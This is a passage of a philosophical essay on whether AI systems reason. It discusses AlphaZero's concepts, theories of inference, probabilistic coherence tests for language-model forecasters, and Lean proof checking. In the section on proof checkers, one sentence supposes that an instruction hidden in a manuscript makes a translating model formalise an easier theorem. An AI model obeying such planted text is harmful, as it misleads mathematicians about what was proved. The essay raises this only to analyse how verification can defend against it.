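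They represented a concept as a list of numbers, v, with one number for each activation in a layer of the network. Multiplying each activation by its number and adding the results gives a score for a position. They looked for a v, with as many zeros as possible, that scored the positions in the chosen continuation higher than those in the rejected ones at every step. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the comparison. A concept in this sense is whatever distinguishes AlphaZero's plan from the alternatives.

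This produced many candidates, including familiar concepts and others that applied to only one position. Two tests reduced the number:

- **Can another program learn it?** Schut and colleagues took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of a concept's positions. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.
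- **Is it new to people?** They tried to reconstruct each v from patterns in the activations that AlphaZero's own games produced, and then from patterns that grandmasters' games produced. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, which eliminated 27.1% of those remaining.

Four grandmasters, all of whom hold or have held world championship titles, took part in the final experiment. Each received three or four concepts that the others did not, with about four puzzles per concept in each round. They first tried to solve the puzzles unaided. Next they studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, with no names or explanations for the concepts. Finally they tried to solve new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

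| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into a pawn advance that weakened Black's king, and then retreated the bishop to the grandmaster's square. A few moves later, AlphaZero could give up its queen for a bishop and a knight, with no immediate return, and still have the better position. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying AlphaZero's play and two of four afterwards. He called an idea in another of the puzzles useful but "not natural".

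Schut and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept. The sample of four people was very small, and the puzzles varied in difficulty. Seeing AlphaZero's moves may also have encouraged the grandmasters to look for surprising moves in general, though players at this level do that anyway. The researchers trained some student programs on random positions for comparison, but had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's play without the selected concepts.

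Even a much larger experiment of this kind would leave it unclear whether the grandmasters had learned AlphaZero's concept or another one that recommends the same moves, because a few puzzles, like the sums in Kripke's example, fit many rules. The test for novelty also compares patterns in games, not what people can say. Schut and colleagues describe one concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and they link another to familiar ideas such as controlling space. They think such descriptions oversimplify, and that a truly new concept may need a new term. But if grandmasters can learn these concepts from examples, they could presumably name them too, so the concepts are not alien in the strong sense.

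The five concepts on which nobody improved are better candidates, but they may have more ordinary explanations. Four examples may be too few to learn from, or the list of numbers may not correspond to any single idea. Researchers could give the grandmasters hundreds of examples and let them play out their own moves against AlphaZero. They could also alter the activations to check that AlphaZero uses the concept in choosing its moves. If it did, and the best players still could not predict where the concept would apply, that would be evidence of a content beyond human understanding, though it would not rule out that they could learn it with more teaching.

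## What makes a system a reasoner, and by what standards can its reasoning be judged?

A grandmaster can find out whether one of AlphaZero's queen sacrifices is good by playing on from that position, but this won't show whether AlphaZero inferred that the move was good or whether one internal state simply caused another. Similarly, an engineer could trace every cause of Harbour's replies about heavy containers and still not know whether they were inferences, and if they weren't, Harbour would have made no mistake in reasoning.

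### A rule is not another premise

Paul Boghossian imagines a depressive who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", goes on to think "But there is so much suffering in the world". The first thought causes the second because of what the first is about. But Boghossian (2018) argues in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* that the man is not inferring, since his fun is not his reason for believing that there is suffering.

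It is tempting to say that a real reasoner has one more belief, that the conclusion follows from the premises. Lewis Carroll, who wrote *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, showed in 1895 why this is not enough. In "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles", the Tortoise accepts two claims:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

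The Tortoise accepts A and B but does not yet accept Z, that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to accept C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees and has Achilles write it down. But the Tortoise can accept A, B and C and still not accept Z, so Achilles asks him to accept D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. By the end of the story, Achilles has written down about a thousand such claims and is still adding more.

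The same thing would happen with a database. A programmer could add a record that reads "Whenever A and 'if A then B' are true, B is true", but the computer would just have one more record. To reach B, it needs an operation that produces a new record from the existing ones. So a reasoner cannot consist only of claims it accepts. It also has to do something with them, and adding another claim cannot replace that step.

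### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Boghossian's own view is that the depressive does not meet the taking condition, which requires a thinker who infers something to take the premises to support the conclusion and to draw the conclusion because of this. She can do this quickly. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) gives the example of someone who wakes up, remembers that it rained in the night, concludes that the streets are wet and chooses shoes to suit. Boghossian thinks the taking in such quick reasoning is tacit, like an experienced user's grasp of how to unlock a phone.

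The taking condition says that inferring involves taking the premises to support the conclusion. This would explain why some combinations of thoughts are so odd. *Against the Taking Condition* (McHugh and Way, 2016) describes a person who infers from her horoscope that she will pass a test, while judging that horoscopes are no evidence about tests. If the condition is true, she is contradicting herself.

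But Carroll's regress threatens the condition. If taking is a belief, the thinker seems to need another inference to get from that belief and the premises to the conclusion. Boghossian replies that general states can guide action directly. A tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to her left can do so without first inferring that she should. This is true, but it weakens the case for the condition. If an intention can lead straight to a stroke, perhaps accepting the premises can lead straight to accepting the conclusion, with no taking in between. Wright (2012) concludes from the regress that philosophers should drop the condition.

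The taking condition also seems to require too much thought. Small children and animals apparently reason without any concept of support. Boghossian answers that children learn to use "so" early, but he is willing to deny that animals reason. One of his examples is the piping plover, which pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators from its nest, and stops doing this for a particular animal once it learns that the animal is harmless. Many people would call that reasoning. Melis, in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, looks for an unreflective kind of taking that animals might have. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition cannot account for all the knowledge people ordinarily think they get by inference.

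McHugh and Way point out that a weaker condition would explain the horoscope example equally well. Perhaps a reasoner only has to avoid taking the premises *not* to support the conclusion. Both a plover and a thermostat can meet that condition, so it cannot fully distinguish inferring from merely being caused to change.

Boghossian excludes machines for a different reason. He is interested in inference as something people can be responsible for doing well or badly, and he says we hold a machine's designers or users responsible for what it does. But responsibility is separable from the other features he lists, including that the thinker holds the conclusion on the basis of the premises and that this basis can be good or bad. Both could be true of a system that nobody would blame.

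### Do language models only associate?

In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that a system makes an inference when it moves from one sentence-like representation to another because of their structure, following a rule built into the system. A rule for modus ponens would work the same way for claims about chairs and claims about couches. The rule could also be a bad one, so a system with a built-in rule for affirming the consequent would still make inferences, though bad ones.

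Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, argue that if language models think at all, they probably only associate. They distinguish association from inference by how others can change the way a system moves from one thought to another. Someone who was sick after eating lutefisk may feel sick whenever she smells it, even if she learns that that serving had been poisoned. She can lose the association by smelling lutefisk many times without being sick (extinction) or by coming to connect the smell with something pleasant (counterconditioning). Arguing with her won't remove it, whereas an inference should respond to reasons.

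Gottlieb and colleagues then consider the ways to change a language model. Further training on text works like extinction. A model trained only on text in which "furiously" follows "sleep" would lose that association after training on Wikipedia, where other words usually follow. Training on human ratings works like counterconditioning, since low scores make replies such as "that's a stupid question" less likely. Engineers can also make a model's choice of words more random, but this affects all its answers rather than targeting a particular step.

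That leaves conversation, which looks much more like giving reasons. If a model says that Baltimore is the capital of Texas, a user can point out that Baltimore isn't in Texas. Gottlieb and colleagues reply that a consideration can be a thinker's own reason only if she believes it. They hold that a model's beliefs are stored in its weights, which a conversation does not change.

This last step is hard to accept. A person with severe amnesia may forget a conversation within minutes, yet during it she can follow an argument and change her mind. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count passing judgements, as well as lasting beliefs, as thoughts, and a model could have passing judgements in its activations. Smolin and Wilder's results fit this suggestion, since the same network gave different probabilities for the same patient after writing different reasoning.

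Performance alone doesn't settle the matter either. *Language and Thought* (2025) counts language models as general reasoners because they regularly make reasonably good inferences on a wide range of subjects. But in 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could hold any conversation by looking up its replies in an enormous table. It would perform just as well without inferring anything. Millière and Buckner note that language models are not such tables, because they produce text that was not in their training data. Whether they reason still depends on how they produce that text.

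Millière and Buckner describe more direct evidence. Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on short programs in which variables get their values from other variables. Given "a = 7, b = a, c = b", for example, it had to trace c back to 7. Early in training it used shortcuts that depended on the content. Later it developed a general way to pass a value along the chain, whatever the variables and values were. Associations between particular symbols could not do that. The experiment shows what a transformer can learn, but a language model trained on ordinary text may often do something else. Kim's finding about syllogisms suggests a mixture, in which other knowledge can override a general circuit.

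We can test whether a conclusion rests on a premise, which is the part of Boghossian's account that matters most here. An engineer can change the system's internal representation of the premise and see whether the conclusion changes as it should, and whether the same operation works for other subjects. If both are true, it is reasonable to call the step an inference and to ask whether it was a good one. Like a child, the system may still be unable to say that its premises support its conclusion.

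### From valid arguments to beliefs

Suppose Fixture, the cricket program, passes that test on most subjects but still accepts its two premises about rain without concluding that the match is off. Frege thought logic prescribes how to think, so he would presumably say Fixture has made a mistake. But Harman's challenge applies here too, since the woman whose brother wasn't home at one o'clock was right not to believe what her premises implied.

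In a paper from 2004, "In What Sense (If Any) Is Logic Normative for Thought?", the philosopher John MacFarlane surveyed the principles that might connect logic with belief. He called them bridge principles. Each begins "If the premises imply the conclusion, then" and continues with a claim about what a thinker should believe. This claim can vary in three ways:

- **Strength.** The thinker ought to do something, is permitted to, or merely has a reason to.
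- **Demand.** She has to believe the conclusion, or only has to avoid disbelieving it, which means believing its negation.
- **Scope.** The "ought" may govern only her attitude to the conclusion, her attitudes to the premises and the conclusion separately, or the combination of the two.

This gives 18 principles, and MacFarlane doubled the number by adding a version of each that covers only implications the thinker knows about. Whether Fixture has made a mistake depends on which principle we apply.

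| If the premises imply the conclusion: | The woman and her brother | Fixture |
|---|---|---|
| If you believe the premises, you ought to believe the conclusion. | She must believe he is at home. | At fault |
| You ought either to believe the conclusion or not to believe all the premises. | She may give up a premise. | At fault |
| You ought not to believe the premises and disbelieve the conclusion. | She may give up a premise. | Not at fault |

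The top-row principle gives the wrong result about the brother. The middle-row principle avoids this but still requires a thinker to accept every trivial consequence of whatever she goes on believing, such as the one about socks and flying pigs. The bottom-row principle avoids both problems but is too lenient by itself, since someone could satisfy it by accepting the premises of every argument and never drawing a conclusion. MacFarlane therefore favoured combining it with a weaker version of the middle-row principle, on which a thinker who believes the premises has a reason, though perhaps not a decisive one, to believe the conclusion. On this view, Fixture has a reason to accept that the match is off, but would break the bottom-row principle only if it denied that the match is off.

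The preface paradox is still a problem for the principle in the bottom row. The writer violates it because she disbelieves what her claims jointly imply, that her book has no mistakes, yet she seems perfectly sensible. Mathematicians are in the same position with the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof runs to thousands of pages by many people. Tanswell and Berg (2025) report in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics* that even mathematicians who worked on the proof think it contains many errors. They accept the theorem anyway because they expect all the errors to be easy to fix.

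The paradox is less puzzling if beliefs come in degrees. Suppose the book makes 300 claims, the author is 99% confident of each, and mistakes in different claims are independent. The probability that all 300 are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. She should therefore be confident of each claim and also confident that the book contains a mistake.

The philosopher Hartry Field proposed a bridge principle for degrees of belief, under which a thinker's doubt about the conclusion of a valid argument should not exceed the sum of her doubts about the premises. If Fixture were 99% confident of each of its two premises, it should be at least 98% confident that the match is off. With 300 premises held at the same confidence, the doubts add up to 300%, so the principle sets no limit on the author's doubt about the conclusion. Long arguments from slightly uncertain premises can therefore fail to support their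 conclusions even if every step is valid.

### Beliefs that lose money

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence and measure it from 0 to 1. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued in the 1920s and 1930s that credences should obey the rules of probability, because someone whose credences break the rules will accept bets that together lose money whatever happens.

Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.5 that it won't. She therefore considers 0.70 a fair price for a bet that pays 1 if it rains, and 0.50 a fair price for a bet that pays 1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker sells her both for 1.20. Exactly one bet will pay, so she gets back 1 and loses 0.20 whether or not it rains. If her credences were 0.4 and 0.5, the bookmaker would buy both bets from her for 0.90 and collect 1. She can avoid both kinds of guaranteed loss only if her credences add up to 1.

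She could refuse to bet, and a weather program may have no money, but the example still reveals a fault in her credences. The two bets together are a promise of 1, which she values at 1.20 when it is described in two parts. The loss is a symptom of this inconsistency in how she evaluates things.

Daniel Paleka and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to language models in "Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters". They generated groups of logically related questions about future events, asked models for probabilities and calculated how much a trader could earn from the inconsistencies. If a model gave both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the 2024 presidential election, a trader could sell it a bet on each party for 0.60, receiving 1.20 and paying out at most 1. This tests whether credences in different claims fit together, which Smolin and Wilder's method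 does not. The forecasters, built on models from 2024, were measurably inconsistent, and the more consistent ones tended to forecast better.

Such measurements assume that the number a model reports is its credence. Millière and Buckner describe doubts about this from Keeling and Street (2025). Models choose their words partly at random, so a reported number depends partly on chance. Researchers can instead ask the same question many times and count the answers, but the result depends on how much randomness the user has allowed. They can also look at the probability the model gives to the word "yes", but nobody has a good account of how the probability of a word relates to confidence in a claim. A small inconsistency might therefore come from the measurement, but this is a less plausible explanation for why the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

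A coherent reasoner can be less reliable than an incoherent one. Suppose it rains in a town on seven days out of ten. One program has a credence of 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in no rain every day. These credences are incoherent because they add up to more than 1, but the credence in rain is exactly right and the credence in no rain is only 0.2 too high. A second program always has credences of 0.1 in rain and 0.9 in no rain, which are coherent but each off by 0.6. If a winning bet pays 1, a bookmaker could sell the first program both bets for 1.20 and make a certain profit of 0.20 a day. He could buy bets on rain from the second program for 0.10 each and make 0.60 a day on average, although he would lose money on dry days.

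The incoherent program is plainly better if we only want a rain forecast. Its incoherence matters more if we want to draw further conclusions from its answers, because it can reach different results from the same opinions depending on which ones it uses. An unfamiliar reasoner may also be reliable only in conditions similar to those people have tested it in. Coherence doesn't solve that problem, but researchers can check for coherence before anyone knows the right answers.

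### Standards for limited reasoners

Probability theory requires a credence of 1 in every logical truth, which no finite reasoner can achieve, and the sure-loss argument seems to require the same for mathematical truths. In 1850, a mathematician who didn't know whether 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime might sensibly have had a credence of 0.5 that it was. But the number equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287, so a bet that it is prime can never pay. Anyone who sold her that bet for 0.50 would have made a certain profit.

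It seems unfair to call the seller irrational, since she had no quick way to do the calculation she would have needed. Cherniak handled similar problems by requiring only some sound inferences, without specifying which. In "Logical Induction" (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a precise standard that still uses losing bets as the test but limits what the other side can compute.

"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's credences as prices in a market, which sets a price between 0 and 1 for each mathematical claim every day. A slow but reliable process proves one claim after another. The traders are computer programs that decide what to buy and sell using limited computation, which may grow no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount. The reasoner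 meets the standard, and is called a logical inductor, if no such trader exploits the market.

Garrabrant and colleagues described an algorithm that meets this standard and proved that the credences of any reasoner that meets it converge and, in the limit, obey the rules of probability. They also proved that such a reasoner can learn a pattern long before it has proofs. Suppose a fast program produces an endless list of provable claims. The reasoner's credence in the nth claim on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if the proofs take far longer to find. If it didn't, a trader could get rich by buying claims from the list. For digits that no fast program can predict, the reasoner learns to give each possible digit a probability of about 10%.

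The standard does not refer to human habits of thought, so it could apply to a very unfamiliar machine. Two logical inductors may also disagree about a difficult claim for a long time without either violating the standard. But because the standard concerns only the long run, it allows any finite number of unreasonable credences, and no record of a system's answers could show a violation. Garrabrant's algorithm is also far too slow to use. Logical induction is therefore more useful as evidence that a limited reasoner can have exact standards than as a test for language models.

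### What a proof checker verifies

A model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer, but in mathematics people can often check the proof without knowing how the model found it.

Lean is a programming language and proof checker. A user writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones by the rules of Lean's logic. In *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), emphasises that other programs can check the same proof independently. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof. Alexeev and Mixon, whom he quotes, had ChatGPT write a Lean proof that settled a problem carrying a $1,000 prize.

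The kernel checks details that human readers miss. The mathematician Terence Tao found a small mistake in one of his papers while putting it into Lean. A step required n to be greater than 3, but he had assumed only that n was greater than 2, which allows n to be 3.

But the kernel checks only the formal statement. If that statement doesn't mean what its readers think, a correct proof may establish a different claim from the one they have in mind. For example, subtraction between natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) in Lean never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. Someone who forgets this when writing a theorem about differences may correctly prove a claim she didn't intend. The kernel also doesn't check whether a theorem is interesting or whether an accompanying explanation in English is any good.

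In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. It warned that results without formal proofs could contain errors. When a result has a Lean proof, a mathematician can confirm the theorem by running Lean's kernel and reading the formal statement, even if she doesn't know how the model works.

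### Does checking provide justification?

Tanswell and Berg deny that checking can give such proofs proper mathematical justification, however reliable language models become. They begin with a version of Kripke's problem. A model might treat 2 + 2 as 4 everywhere except on the 1,389th line of a proof, where it gives 5. They admit that people, like models, may learn from finitely many examples. But people share a biology and a culture, and long experience shows that they rarely differ in this way and are easy to correct when they do. Models already fail in strange places, so Tanswell and Berg think the worry about them is practical.

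Past success would therefore give only a probability that the next proof is right. They compare this with the Miller-Rabin test, a quick procedure for deciding whether a large number is prime. By repeating the test with randomly chosen numbers, a mathematician can make the chance of error as small as she likes, perhaps smaller than the chance of a mistake in an ordinary proof, but mathematicians still don't count the result as a proof.

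Tanswell and Berg argue that a model's past record matters even if someone checks each proof, because people are bad at this kind of checking. They borrow the writer Cory Doctorow's term "reverse centaur" for a person who has to watch over a machine's work, in contrast to a "centaur", a person helped by a machine. Mathematicians often judge a colleague's proof by its main ideas and look closely at the places where people usually go wrong. But a model may make a mistake in a routine sentence that no competent mathematician would get wrong, and its fluent style makes the error harder to notice. As models improve, errors become rarer and a bored reader becomes more likely to miss them.

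This argument is persuasive about manuscripts without formal proofs. Nobody could read hundreds of them with perfect attention, and the better the first hundred were, the less carefully most people would read the rest. But mathematicians can divide the work, and several independent readers may catch what one misses. The argument shows that careful checking is difficult and takes a lot of work, but not that a mathematician who has understood every step of a short proof lacks justification because a model wrote it.

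Tanswell and Berg extend their argument to proof checkers by considering a model that translates an informal proof into Lean. They rightly note that if the checker rejects the translation, the original may still be sound, since there are many ways to mistranslate a proof. They also worry that even if the checker accepts the translation, the model may have added an assumption, argued in a circle or made the theorem trivial. Someone might even hide an instruction in a manuscript that makes the model translate an easier theorem. A person would have to look for these faults, which would make them a reverse centaur again.

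These dangers are not equally serious. Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on, so a user can easily find an unwelcome one. The kernel rejects any proof that uses its own conclusion as a step. It checks line 1,389 like every other line, so it would also reject a proof that relied on 2 + 2 being 5 there. A model's odd concepts can mislead readers only through the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses. Those are usually much shorter than the proof, and mathematicians can write them before the model begins. Tanswell and Berg quote the computer scientist Talia Ringer making almost this point, that a model's unreliability does not matter when it proves theorems "we have already stated".

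Reading the statement can still be hard. A new theory may need dozens of definitions, and a mistake in one could make the main theorem trivial. Mathematicians can test definitions on familiar cases, such as by checking that a definition of "prime" includes 7 and excludes 9, but they may not think of the case that would expose the mistake. For such results, Tanswell and Berg's warning about tired readers still applies, but only to a few pages rather than the whole proof.

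Scientific American reports a case in which this problem is small. Gauss, an AI system from the company Math, Inc., produced a complete Lean version of Maryna Viazovska's proof about the densest way to pack spheres in eight-dimensional space. Mathematicians already knew the theorem and its proof, so they could check the formal statement against them. One success does not refute Tanswell and Berg, who expect translation to improve and say their argument does not depend on present failures. But if people can verify the statement, they do not have to rely on the translator's track record.

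Tanswell and Berg could still say that running a kernel is an experiment on a physical machine, so the result is only very probable. The same is true of the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any flat map and whose proof uses a computer to check a huge number of cases. Tanswell and Berg acknowledge that mathematicians have largely accepted it. If the four colour theorem is properly justified, a correctly stated theorem with a Lean proof seems to be too. If it isn't, the problem lies in using computers in proofs, not in language models or their concepts.

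Their argument is strongest on understanding. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, points out that mathematicians want more from mathematics than true statements. A million-line formal proof may establish a theorem without showing anyone why it is true. But some human proofs also explain very little, and a model's proof may contain an idea that people can learn, just as grandmasters learned from AlphaZero.

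A Lean proof also reveals little about the reasoner that found it. A program that produced random symbols until Lean's kernel accepted them would have a valid proof but no reasons for any line of it. Most reasoning can't be verified by running a program over it. When a model infers from a woman's symptoms that she has preeclampsia, her doctor instead has to know how often the model is right about such patients, and whether its answer would have changed if her blood pressure had been normal.
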